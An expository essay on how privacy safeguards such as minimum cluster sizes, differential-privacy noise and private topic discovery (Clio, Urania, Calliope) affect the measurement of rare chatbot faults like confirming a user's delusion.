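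The fault would show up only in topics where it is concentrated. If it occurred in 2% of a 1,350-conversation cluster about spiritual experiences, there would be about 27 cases, usually enough to pass the minimum. Readers would learn about those 27 and might conclude that the problem is specific to conversations about spirituality, while the other 163 cases, scattered across other topics, would stay hidden.

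A map of the published counts by country would mostly show where Claude has many users. Appel and colleagues found that the United States accounted for 21.6% of a million Claude.ai conversations. At the same rate of 0.076%, that would be about 164 cases. A country with 0.5% of the conversations would have about four, which the company would withhold.

Merging small clusters avoids these losses but makes the count harder to interpret. If the system combines ten conversations about confirmed delusions with twelve about astrology, the merged cluster of 22 meets the minimum size. But 22 is not the number of delusion cases, or even a reliable upper limit, since other clusters may contain more.

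How much useful information a merger loses depends on what the analyst wants to learn. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) plotted how much of their work survey respondents thought AI could do against other measures of their occupations' exposure to AI. To protect privacy, the company grouped occupations that had few respondents with others of similar exposure. This should largely preserve the trend in the plot, because the grouped occupations were already close together on the scale being studied, but it erases what the people in any one small occupation answered. Clio groups conversations by the meaning of their summaries. If the summaries cover only the request, this grouping does not preserve information about a rare fault in the same way, because Claude may have behaved well toward one user and badly toward another who asked for the same thing.

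### Conversations and accounts

Clio sets a separate minimum for the number of accounts in a category, so that one heavy user cannot fill it alone. Under the rule that Handa and colleagues used, 15 cases from five accounts pass, but 40 cases from four accounts do not.

A minimum number of accounts per cluster can hide a behavior that is fairly common when measured in conversations, if a few people produce most of the cases. For example, a person with a delusion may bring it to the chatbot day after day. If the chatbot repeatedly confirms it, that is arguably worse than a single lapse.

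It also changes what a reader can infer from a blank. If the category failed the conversation minimum, it has at most 14 conversations and so at most 14 accounts. If it failed the account minimum, it has at most four accounts but could have any number of conversations. A blank therefore means that at most 14 accounts are involved, but it sets no limit on conversations. The limit of 1 in 11,400 calculated above applies only if few people contributed more than one case.

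In a small random sample, that condition usually holds. If the company samples 1% of its traffic, a person with ten relevant conversations contributes 0.1 of a conversation on average, so nearly every case comes from a different account. The account minimum becomes important when the sample is a large part of the traffic or an analyst first searches all the traffic for the behavior. It can also matter when a few accounts are extremely active. Four automated accounts with 1,000 cases each would put about 40 conversations into a 1% sample, and the company would withhold them all.

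Handa and colleagues checked whether counting accounts instead of conversations changed their results. They were concerned that programmers, who often open several short conversations about one problem, would inflate computing's share. The shares of broad occupational categories were almost the same either way. But those categories contain thousands of conversations from many people, so the comparison is weak evidence about a fault with a few dozen cases.

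### Recovering a suppressed count by subtraction

Subtraction can reveal a withheld count. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show "low" frustration and 29% show "medium". If every conversation must fall into one of three levels, the remaining one is "high", even if the company doesn't publish that count.

For a rare behavior, a yes-or-no question is the simplest design, but its suppressed count is also the easiest to recover. Suppose the question covers 250,000 conversations, and the company withholds the "yes" count but publishes the total and the 249,990 "no" answers. Readers can subtract to find that there were 10 "yes" answers. Subtraction still works with an added "unclear" option if its count is also large enough to publish.

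Anthropic considers such a recovery a privacy harm only if the number leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, a small group or an organization. This position helps anyone measuring rare behaviors, since a bare count of ten in a quarter of a million reveals very little about who the ten were. It also means that the minimum cluster size hides a small category's description and any breakdown of it more than it hides the category's size.

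Subtraction gives an exact count only if the other numbers are exact. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, if two levels are reported as 70% and 29%, rounded to the nearest whole percent, the third could contain from 2 to 20 conversations. In the yes-or-no example, "no" would round to 100%, which is compatible with as many as 1,250 "yes" cases.

It also works poorly when several categories are missing, because the reader learns only their sum. The sum may still narrow the range. If two suppressed answers together account for eight conversations, neither can have more than eight, which is a tighter limit than 14.

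Anthropic's Economic Index data contain this kind of remainder. Each work task has a category called "not_classified", so that the percentages within the task add up to 100%. According to the documentation, it combines conversations that the company filtered out for privacy with conversations that the model could not classify. If a task has 500 conversations, with 488 in published patterns and 12 in "not_classified", a withheld pattern could have anywhere from 0 to 12 cases, since some or all of the 12 might be conversations the model could not classify. The remainder gives an upper limit for the withheld pattern, and keeping it in the table prevents the published shares from looking larger than they are.

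Official statistical agencies often withhold a second number so that readers can't work out the first by subtraction. In the frustration example, an agency could protect the one "high" conversation by also withholding the count of 29 "medium" ones. Readers would lose the exact "medium" count and know only that the two levels together had 30 conversations and, with a minimum of 15, that "high" had between 0 and 14 of them. In the yes-or-no example, the agency would also have to withhold the count of 249,990 "no" answers and could publish only the sample size.

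## What does differential-privacy noise do to a rare count?

Withholding small counts protects people only against calculations the publisher has foreseen. Suppose a company reports that its chatbot confirmed a delusion in 16 conversations. The tenant who wrote about the hallway light then deletes her account, and the company publishes the table again with a count of 15. Anyone who knows that only she left can conclude that one of the 16 conversations was hers. A minimum cluster size of 15 doesn't prevent this, because both counts meet it.

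Differential privacy prevents it by adding random noise to the published number, so that a result such as 15.3 is almost as likely with the tenant's conversation in the data as without it. The noise is just as large for a true count of 5 as for one of 50,000, so it hardly affects the count of a common behavior but can overwhelm the count of a rare one. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists this larger effect on small groups among the method's hazards.

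### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains one more protected unit, such as a conversation. Let M be a procedure with some randomness that turns a dataset into a published result. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and 1.1 when ε is 0.1.

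The Survey Statistician (2026), a periodical for survey researchers, explains epsilon as a limit on detection. Suppose someone uses the published result to test whether the tenant's conversation was in the data, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If δ is zero, the chance of correctly detecting her is at most e^ε times 5%, or 13.6% at epsilon 1 and 5.5% at epsilon 0.1. At epsilon 3, the definition allows a chance of about 95%, which is little protection. *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy* (Kao and Reiter, 2025) reports that the research literature recommends epsilon values around one or less, but organizations use larger ones to get more accurate numbers.

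Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as publishing the whole dataset. δ has to be very small compared with one divided by the number of records. A procedure that independently published each of 250,000 conversations in full with probability one in a million would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.000001, but would expose at least one conversation in about 22% of releases. The usual procedures have much milder failures.

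The guarantee holds whatever else a reader knows and whatever further calculations they do on the published result. The person who saw the tenant leave learns little from comparing two noisy counts, as long as the company keeps track of how much privacy the two releases use up together.

### Laplace noise on a count of five

The standard way to protect a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Its spread depends on a scale b:

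b = maximum contribution / ε

The maximum contribution is the most that one protected unit can change the count. It is 1 for a yes-or-no question when the protected unit is a single conversation. The probability density of the noise falls by a factor of e each time the distance from zero grows by b. One conversation moves the true count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any published value by at most a factor of e^(1/b), which is e^ε. This mechanism needs no δ.

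The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times its scale b, or about 1.41b. Suppose a sample of 250,000 conversations contains five in which Claude confirmed a delusion. The sampling error is √5, or about 2.2 cases. With an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. Because the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is √(5 + 2), or 2.6, so the noise widens the uncertainty by less than a fifth. With an epsilon of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 14, nearly three times the count.

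The noise equals the sampling error when the expected count is 2/ε², which is 2 cases at epsilon 1 and 200 at epsilon 0.1. Sharma and colleagues counted about 1,140 cases of severe reality distortion, well above both thresholds, so noise at epsilon 0.1 would have widened the uncertainty in their total by only about 8%.

A larger sample also helps, because it contains more cases while the noise stays the same. In five million conversations, a behavior that occurs once in 50,000 would have about 100 cases, with a sampling error of 10. The noise of 14 would still be the larger error, but the company would learn the rate's order of magnitude.

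### An interval that includes both errors

Readers of a noisy count need an interval that covers sampling error and noise together. Kao and Reiter give the variance of a published share as

p(1 − p)/n + 2/(n²ε²)

where p is the true rate and n the number of conversations. The first term is sampling error and the second is Laplace noise. The quickest interval takes the published number plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. For a published count of 5 at epsilon 1, it runs from −0.2 to 10.2, and a negative number of cases is impossible.

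Kao and Reiter compare this shortcut with methods that model the noise explicitly. Their exact interval contains every true rate that could plausibly have produced the published number, given both sampling and noise. They also test Bayesian intervals, which start with a broad range of possible rates and update it using the published number. Several methods performed reasonably in their simulations, and they judge the Bayesian ones the most attractive. Their exact method tries about 1,000 candidate rates between 0 and 1, spaced about 0.1 percentage points apart, so an analyst of rare behaviors would need a much finer grid.

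The table applies the exact approach to a published count of 5 from 250,000 conversations, with cases following the Poisson distribution.

| Epsilon for this count | Standard deviation of the noise | 95% interval for the expected count | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 to 11.9 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0 to 37 | 1 in 6,800 |
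| 0.01 | 141 | 0 to 306 | 1 in 820 |

At epsilon 1, the interval is almost the same as without differential privacy. At epsilon 0.1, the result is compatible with a behavior that never happens. At epsilon 0.01, it is also compatible with a rate above the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found. A company that divides an epsilon of 1 evenly among 100 questions has an epsilon of 0.01 for each.

Nobody can calculate these intervals unless the company publishes the sample size, the type of noise and its scale. Publishing them costs no privacy.

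Comparisons between models need the same care. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (2026) shows that the usual confidence intervals for the ratio of two rates remain valid when the noise is small relative to the sampling error, but not when it is large. If one model produces 5 cases and another produces 10, and each count has noise at epsilon 0.1, the noise in the difference of 5 has a standard deviation of 20. The problem shrinks as counts grow. *Differentially private ratio statistics* (2025) reports simulations in which the noise at a reasonable epsilon biased the ratio less than sampling did.

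### Why rounding up to zero inflates rare rates

With five true cases and an epsilon of 0.1, the published number is negative about 30% of the time. A company may want to replace negative results with zero, since a table that reports −7 delusions looks wrong. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it raises the average published count, because the noise is symmetric and the replacement raises the negative results without lowering any others.

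McGlinchey and Mason (2021), in *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy*, give the average excess for a true count q as

(b/2) × e^(−q/b)

For five cases at epsilon 0.1, b is 10 and the excess is about 3, so the published count averages 8 rather than 5. At the same epsilon, the published count for a behavior that never occurs averages 5. At epsilon 1, the excess for five cases is only 0.003, because the noise almost never takes the count below zero.

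The excess adds up across categories. Suppose a company asks about 100 faults at an epsilon of 0.01 each, and every fault has five true cases. After rounding, each count averages about 53, so the table would total about 5,300 cases on average, when the real total is 500. Averaging a year of rounded monthly results wouldn't remove the excess, because every month's figure is too high on average.

Drawing new noise until the result is positive is worse. McGlinchey and Mason show that this method doubles epsilon, so the noise scale has to double to keep the original guarantee. For a true count of five at epsilon 0.1, the published count would then average about 21. They also prove that every way of converting Laplace results into nonnegative numbers is biased for at least some true counts.

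*Integer Subspace Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a related problem in the US census. The Census Bureau's method kept state totals exact and forced all counts to be zero or more, so errors tended to be positive for small counties and negative for large ones. A company that forced its noisy categories to add up to exactly 250,000 conversations would probably shift cases from common behaviors to rare ones in the same way. The bias disappears when the counts are large relative to the noise. In 1,000 simulations of the paper's own method on county populations, no county's count fell below zero.

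The remedy is to publish the raw noisy number, even if it is negative. The Census Bureau has also released its noisy counts in this form, according to Kao and Reiter. A company could publish a rounded version next to the raw one.

### Protecting a person rather than a conversation

So far the protected unit has been one conversation, as in Google's Urania. But someone trying to find out whether a frequent user is in the data could learn this from any of that user's conversations.

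Suppose the company protects users instead of single conversations and lets each user add up to ten conversations to the count. The maximum contribution is then 10, so at epsilon 1 the noise has a scale of 10 and a standard deviation of about 14, rather than 1.4. Keeping the smaller noise would give a user with ten conversations very weak protection. Under what Vadhan calls group privacy, an epsilon of 1 for one conversation becomes an epsilon of 10 for ten, so including that user's conversations could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

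Some companies have openly chosen the weaker unit of protection. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a dataset about shared web links that Facebook released with protection for single actions, such as one user viewing one post. Facebook explained that this required much less noise than protecting users.

Protecting users also requires a cap on each user's contribution, since otherwise no finite amount of noise would be enough. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes how a low cap discards some data from the most active users, who may be the most interesting, while a high cap requires adding enough noise to everyone's data to hide them.

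Suppose a sample contains 100 cases, of which 40 come from 40 different users and 60 from a single user. At epsilon 1:

| Cap per user | Cases after the cap | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 14 |
| 60 | 100 | 85 |

None of these gives a good estimate of the 100 cases. According to *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022), a correction applied afterward, with no loss of privacy, can greatly reduce the bias from capping if users' contributions follow certain statistical patterns. Those patterns would be hard to rely on when one person produces most of the cases.

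Two other ways of protecting users reduce accuracy less. The first is to count users who experienced the behavior at least once. Each user then adds at most one to the count, so a cap of 1 excludes nothing. In the example, the count would be 41 users, with noise of 1.4. This gives a share of users rather than of conversations, which may be more useful if one person's repeated delusion is a single problem.

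The company can also sample a small part of its traffic, so that nearly every case comes from a different user. In a 1% sample, capping cases at one per user would lose only about 4% of the expected contribution of someone with ten relevant conversations. The cap therefore barely changes the count of conversations, and the noise stays at 1.4. This works for a company with hundreds of millions of conversations, because its 1% sample still contains plenty of cases.

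### Many questions share one budget

Each published answer reveals a little, and under the simplest rule, which Vadhan calls basic composition, the epsilons of separate releases add. A company that wants a total epsilon of 1 for 100 yes-or-no questions can give each question an epsilon of 0.01. The noise in each count then has a scale of 100 and a standard deviation of about 141. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, that standard deviation is 0.057% of the sample, nearly 30 times a true rate of 0.002%.

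Noise that is smaller than the sampling error of a common behavior can be much larger than that of a rare one. For a behavior that occurs in half of 250,000 conversations, the sampling error is 250 cases, so noise of 141 is tolerable. For a behavior with five cases, the sampling error is about 2. Theoretical results can therefore understate the problem for rare behaviors. Vadhan reports that a company can answer nearly as many questions as it has records while keeping the error below the sampling error, but this refers to the sampling error of a common behavior.

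Tighter accounting helps when there are many questions. Basic composition assumes that every answer gives the tenant away in the same direction. With independent noise, some answers will suggest that her conversation is in the data and others that it isn't, and these hints partly cancel. If the company accepts a small δ, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. One way to use this is to add noise from the normal (Gaussian) distribution. A standard formula, which Razeghi (2026) gives in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, sets its standard deviation at

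√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × √(number of questions) / ε

when one conversation can add at most one to each count. For 100 questions, an epsilon of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the result is about 53. That is much better than 141 but still ten times a count of five.

The company can reduce the noise more by asking one question with 100 mutually exclusive answers. Adding one conversation then changes only one count, and by only one, so every count can have the full epsilon of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. However, a conversation with two faults counts under only one of them. If the company lets the model mark up to three faults per conversation, one conversation can change the counts by three in total, and all 100 counts need Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 4.2.

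The budget can also be split unevenly. With a total epsilon of 1, a company that cares most about one rare fault could use half to count that fault, with noise of 2.8, and divide the rest among the other 99 questions, with noise of about 280 each. For a topic with 10,000 conversations, noise of 280 is an error of about 3%.

Repeated measurement can also use up the privacy budget. If the protected unit is a conversation and each one belongs to a single month, twelve monthly counts use no more of the budget than one, because no conversation affects two counts. If the protected unit is a user, someone who uses the chatbot all year can affect every count, and twelve releases at epsilon 1 add up to an epsilon of 12 under basic composition. A company that promises its users a fixed epsilon for the whole year then has to add more noise each month or publish less often.

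### Categories that nobody named in advance

When a system creates its own categories, as Clio does with its clusters, a category's name can reveal a conversation even if noise has been added to its count. Suppose the tenant's conversation is the only one about coded hallway lights. If a category with that name appears in the table, readers can tell that someone had such a conversation.

Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially private partition selection*, describe two solutions. One is for the company to fix the list of categories before looking at the data and publish a noisy count for each, including those with no cases. Because the list doesn't depend on whose data is included, the company doesn't have to hide any category. Conversations that fit none of the categories are not counted.

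If the company wants to discover categories from the data, it has to drop the small ones after adding noise. The threshold follows from the definition. Assume that each user contributes to only one category and counts once in it. When a category has a single user, removing that user makes it impossible for the category to appear. It may therefore appear with a probability of at most δ when the user is present. The noisy count is 1 plus Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, and the chance that it reaches a threshold T is

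½ × e^(−ε(T − 1))

Setting this equal to δ gives

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

With a δ of one in a million, T is about 14 for an epsilon of 1 and about 132 for an epsilon of 0.1.

A category with five users reaches a threshold of 14 only if the noise adds more than nine, which happens about once in 18,000 releases. With both sampling and noise included, a category with 10 expected users appears in about 12% of releases, compared with 8% under the fixed minimum of 15 in the previous section. The two rules hide about the same categories, and the counts that pass either one are too high on average.

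A cleverer rule can't rescue the category with five users. Under the definition, each additional user can multiply the chance of publication by at most e^ε and add at most δ. Starting from zero users, with epsilon 1 and δ one in a million, the chance is at most 1 in a million for one user, 3.7 in a million for two, 11 for three and 86 for five. Desfontaines and colleagues prove that a rule exists which reaches this limit, given for small categories by

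δ × (e^(nε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

where n is the number of users. Even this best possible rule publishes a category with five users only about once in 11,700 releases. So the loss is a consequence of the guarantee itself.

If a user can appear in several categories, the threshold rises further. Desfontaines and colleagues suggest dividing the privacy budget by the number of categories per user when that number is three or fewer. With three, each category gets an epsilon of one-third, and the threshold becomes about 44. Harrison and Manurangsi (2026), in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, develop a rule that uses tighter accounting when users appear in several categories. They also find that publishing counts along with category names unavoidably makes small categories harder to detect, so an analyst who needs only the names can find somewhat smaller categories.

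The way to count a rare behavior with the least privacy budget is to put it on the list before the measurement. The company can't take the names on the list from the conversations it will count unless it uses part of the budget to choose them. Razeghi's system takes the names from public data or a separate set of records. The privacy guarantee then covers the people whose conversations are counted, but not those whose records supplied the names.

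### Noise added on each user's device

All of these methods require users to trust the company to hold the true answers and add the noise afterwards. Randomized response, which dates from surveys in the 1960s, doesn't require that trust. Each person's device answers the yes-or-no question, changes the answer with a certain probability and reports only the result.

For an epsilon of 1, the device reports the true answer with a probability of e/(1 + e), or 73.1%, and the opposite with a probability of 26.9%. The company knows these probabilities and can correct for them:

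estimated rate = (share of "yes" reports − 0.269) / 0.462

where 0.462 is the difference between the two probabilities. The correction is right on average, but the error is large. Take 250,000 reports, five of them from conversations in which the chatbot really confirmed a delusion. About 67,000 devices report "yes" by chance, and that number varies by about 220 from one run to the next. The five real cases raise it by only 2.3 on average.

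After the correction, the standard deviation of the estimated rate is about 0.19 percentage points, nearly a hundred times the true rate of 0.002%. The company would need about 2.3 billion reports to reduce the standard deviation to the true rate. With 250,000 reports, raising epsilon to 4 would still leave a standard deviation of 0.028 points, 14 times the true rate.

The noise is so large because randomized response adds noise to each of the 250,000 reports separately. When the company adds noise once to the total, the error in the rate shrinks in proportion to the number of conversations. With randomized response, it shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number, as Vadhan explains.

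Randomized response also does little to protect users of a chatbot that runs on the company's servers, since the company must receive the conversation to answer it. The method makes more sense for data that would otherwise never leave the user's device.

### What each design costs

The table shows how common a behavior must be for the standard deviation of the noise to fall to a fifth of the count. Every row uses a total epsilon of 1, and sampling error adds further uncertainty.

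| Design | Noise in 250,000 conversations | Rate needed with 250,000 | Rate needed with 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named behavior, one conversation protected | 1.4 | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 707,000 |
| One named behavior, users with up to ten conversations protected | 14 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 71,000 |
| 100 questions, Gaussian noise, one conversation protected | 53 | 1 in 940 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 100 questions, even split under basic composition, one conversation protected | 141 | 1 in 350 | 1 in 7,100 |
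| One named behavior, randomized response | 480 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 470 |

Noise adds little error to a rare count when the company names the behavior in advance, limits each person to one case, asks few overlapping questions and adds the noise once to a count from millions of conversations. At a rate of 1 in 707,000, five million conversations would contain about seven cases, and the sampling error would be nearly twice the noise. Noise can make the count useless when heavy users can add many cases, when 100 questions split the privacy budget evenly or when every device adds its own noise. If the system has to discover the behavior itself, a larger epsilon lowers the threshold for reporting it, but at an epsilon of 1, a fault that only five people in the sample have encountered will almost never appear.

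## How do analysis systems with formal privacy guarantees handle small topics?

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee because its designers judged one hard to apply to free text. Researchers at Google took up this problem in *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They object that Clio's protection depends on how well a language model follows instructions such as leaving out proper nouns. They argue that nobody can state this protection exactly, and that the system is hard to maintain because instructions that work with one model may fail with the next.

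Urania gives the model that writes its published text only a few keywords, chosen from noisy counts, and never the conversations themselves. Its privacy guarantee therefore covers everything it publishes, but a topic has to be fairly large to be represented accurately.

### How Urania describes a cluster

Urania begins much as Clio does, with a one-sentence summary of each conversation and an embedding of that summary. The remaining steps differ:

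1. A differentially private version of k-means computes the cluster centers with noise. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest center but never publishes the assignments.
2. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops the cluster if the noisy size falls below a threshold.
3. For each remaining cluster, Urania samples some conversations, and a model picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
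4. A model writes a title and a short description from those keywords alone.

The keyword list limits what a description can express. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. A comparison system without formal guarantees filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the list. The tenant's conversation would probably be mislabeled too. Even if enough conversations like hers formed a cluster, a list of 200 words for all of a chatbot's traffic is unlikely to include "delusion", so readers might see a fairly accurate count under a title about home repairs.

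Noise makes uncommon keywords even harder to detect. Because each conversation can contribute five keywords, the noise in a keyword count has a scale of 5 divided by epsilon. At an epsilon of 1, the largest of 200 such noise values averages about 26, so a keyword that only five conversations share would usually rank below keywords that none of the conversations contain. At an epsilon of 5, the largest noise value averages about 5, and the shared keyword has a reasonable chance of ranking above them.

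Like the categories in the previous section, the keywords can reveal a conversation if they come from private data. Liu and colleagues built the keyword list in several ways, including noisy selection from the private conversations and a list from WildChat. At the same epsilon settings, Urania recovered between 45% and 59% of topics, depending on the list.

### What Urania loses as epsilon shrinks

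Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Anthropic has not released Clio's code, so they compared Urania with their own simplified version of Clio, whose clusters averaged about 150 conversations. They extracted topics from both systems' descriptions and measured what share of the simplified version's topics Urania also captured. The epsilon totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

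| Epsilon for clustering | Epsilon for keyword counts | Total epsilon | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | None | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

The research literature recommends an epsilon of about one or less, but even the strictest setting has a total epsilon of 5. The guarantee also covers only one conversation. By the group-privacy rule, a user with ten conversations in the data would have an epsilon of 50, which offers no protection in practice. Liu and colleagues leave the protection of whole users to future work.

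The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest noisy setting to 300 at the strictest. If the clusters cover roughly the same conversations, they become about 12 times as large on average, and small topics merge into broad ones. The first step down in epsilon, from 17 to 14, reduced the number of clusters by 11% but topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering algorithm systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they could not identify which kinds from their evaluation.

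They trace much of the loss to the private version of k-means. With a tight privacy budget, it finds fewer usable centers and places many of them so far from any real conversation that some attract none. Small groups presumably lose their centers first. The test provides no direct evidence on rare behaviors, though. A typical cluster in the comparison had ten times the minimum of 15 conversations in the first Anthropic Economic Index report, and even topics of that size were disappearing.

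Some of the paper's other scores hardly changed as epsilon fell. The average similarity between each Urania description and the closest one from the simplified pipeline was 0.75 at the loosest setting and 0.77 at the strictest. This score covers only the descriptions Urania produced, so a missing topic can't lower it. A language model judge also preferred Urania's description in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because broad titles look comprehensive. When the judge scored the descriptions one at a time, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suggest that human readers might notice the lost detail more than the model judge did.

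### The test for leaks

Liu and colleagues also tested whether Urania reveals less than the simplified pipeline. They wrote 99 artificial conversations on everyday topics and one sensitive conversation about health, then ran each system 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half of the runs. They used a simple detector to guess whether each run had included it, based on how closely any published description resembled it.

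Liu and colleagues report the area under the curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a random run with the sensitive conversation higher than a random run without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the simplified pipeline, which they describe as a clear difference.

The evidence that Urania leaks less than Clio is weak. With 100 runs of each kind, an area under the curve near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.05. The simplified pipeline also lacks Clio's minimum cluster size, its instructions to omit personal details and its final privacy check, so its score doesn't measure how much Clio leaks. Urania ran with an epsilon of 21, which makes its mathematical guarantee almost meaningless. If Urania did leak less, it was more likely because the writing model saw only keywords than because of the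 guarantee. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might do better against either system.

### Later designs

*Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google researchers, reports that Urania deteriorates rapidly at small epsilon, where it cannot form a reasonable number of clusters or describe them well. The paper's replacement drops Urania's embeddings and k-means. A model extracts keywords from each conversation, and the system keeps only those whose noisy counts pass a threshold. A model then proposes topics from these keywords and their frequencies, another call sorts the conversations into those topics, and the process repeats within each topic.

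With a small privacy budget, fewer keywords remain, and Calliope tends to produce broad topics rather than incoherent ones. Cohen and colleagues compared the systems on six public datasets at epsilons of 0.1, 1 and 10. Calliope's groups matched human-made labels better than Urania's, and a model could more easily match conversations to their groups using Calliope's descriptions. Calliope costs more to run, about $175 compared with $40 for Urania on a dataset of a million short requests. Both systems protect single conversations.

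Calliope can't discover small topics. If each conversation contributes five keywords, with an epsilon of 1 and a δ of one in a million, a keyword needs a noisy count of about 80 to be kept. Dividing the privacy budget among several levels raises that threshold. In a topic of 60 conversations, almost no keyword would reach it. The model would then propose subtopics from its general knowledge, so it might name a familiar kind of problem but would be unlikely to name one that nobody expected.

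Private discovery can miss low-frequency categories, especially when many questions share the privacy budget, and *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) is designed to compensate. The system discovers what categories it can from the conversations, then asks a model to suggest others that ought to exist, given a description of the dataset. It then reclassifies the conversations whose own categories were lost in private discovery. From the results it builds an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real data, which analysts can query without using any more of the privacy budget. On WildChat, a model answering factual questions was 12.7 percentage points more accurate with this table than with the best competing system's output. That result concerns analysts' questions in general, and the table's figures for a rare category still depend on a noisy count.

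Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier Google design that runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator cannot read. The model assigns each conversation to categories there, and the system releases only totals with differential-privacy noise. The hardware protects conversations during processing, which Urania's guarantee does not cover. It does not help the system find small topics, because the design discovers its categories with the same kind of threshold.

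### Two million image requests

Google has also used Urania on its own traffic. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026) studied 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people asked the Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. No researcher saw an image or a prompt. A model sorted the conversations into five broad categories, such as marketing and education, and Urania grouped them into about 830 clusters. As an additional protection, the team dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations.

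The total epsilon was at most 0.04 for each conversation, a tiny fraction of the 5 to 17 in the original tests. It does not follow that the results contain a hundred times as much noise. Tucker-Ray and colleagues drew a random sample, and sampling itself protects people, because an outsider can't know whether a particular conversation was in it. If each conversation enters the sample with probability q, a procedure with a given epsilon on the sample has a smaller one for the traffic as a whole:

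ε for all traffic = ln(1 + q × (e^(ε for the sample) − 1))

Analyzing only a 1% sample, for example, lowers an epsilon of 1.6 to about 0.04. An effect like this presumably made the study possible. Without it, 21 yes-or-no questions sharing an epsilon of 0.04 would each have noise with a standard deviation of about 740 conversations, and the average cluster had only about 2,500 conversations.

Those 21 questions covered features of the requests, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting or remove a person. The model then answered multiple-choice questions, some of which applied to only one category. For marketing images, it identified whether the brand already existed, and for educational images, it identified the user's role, the subject and the school level. Tucker-Ray and colleagues told the model to choose "other" or "not applicable" often in the educational questions and to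 pick a specific answer only when confident. This should reduce false positives but miss more true cases.

The smallest shares in the study's country tables are 0.4%, for requests in the style of internet memes in countries such as Brazil and Egypt. That is about five times the rate Sharma and colleagues found for severe reality distortion and 200 times Anthropic's figure for election violations. The tables include only countries with more than 100 conversations with the feature, so a country with a 0.4% share needed about 25,000 sampled conversations to appear. Among marketing and educational images, meme formats and humor were so uncommon that they "did not register".

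A single question about the whole sample could have measured much rarer behaviors. A behavior that occurs in 0.076% of conversations would appear in about 1,600 of the 2.1 million, far more than the minimum of 50. The accuracy of the labels would still be uncertain, because Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check them against the conversations. They treat their results as directional, better suited to ranking features than to measuring them precisely. The results also cover only what users requested, because the analysis did not include the images that Gemini produced.

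### Totals for concepts fixed in advance

If a fault, such as confirming a delusion, occurs in many kinds of conversation, readers can't get its total from cluster sizes. They also can't use cluster sizes to track the fault from month to month, because the clusters change with each run.

Razeghi makes this argument about Urania and proposes using a list of concepts that is fixed before the analysis. A program compares each record with the list and spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the few concepts that fit best. For example, a review of a skin cream might add 0.52 to "dry skin", 0.31 to "pump dispenser" and 0.17 to "absorbs quickly". The system sums the weights for each concept across all records, adds noise and publishes the ten largest totals, which Razeghi calls a semantic plan. A language model writes a summary from the plan, and a separate checker rejects any claim that the plan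 doesn't support.

Each record adds at most 1 to all the totals combined, so the noise in each total does not grow with the length of the list. The same is true for a question whose answers are mutually exclusive. The system can also protect whole users by scaling down their weights if these add up to more than a cap.

Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints, beauty-product reviews and restaurant reviews, but not on chatbot conversations. The version that adds noise to every total kept most of the weight that the ten largest concepts had without noise, though it sometimes chose different concepts near the cutoff, where the totals were close. A second version, which uses part of the privacy budget to choose the concepts, lost more of that weight at small epsilon. Both versions did well at larger epsilon with a cap on each reviewer's contribution.

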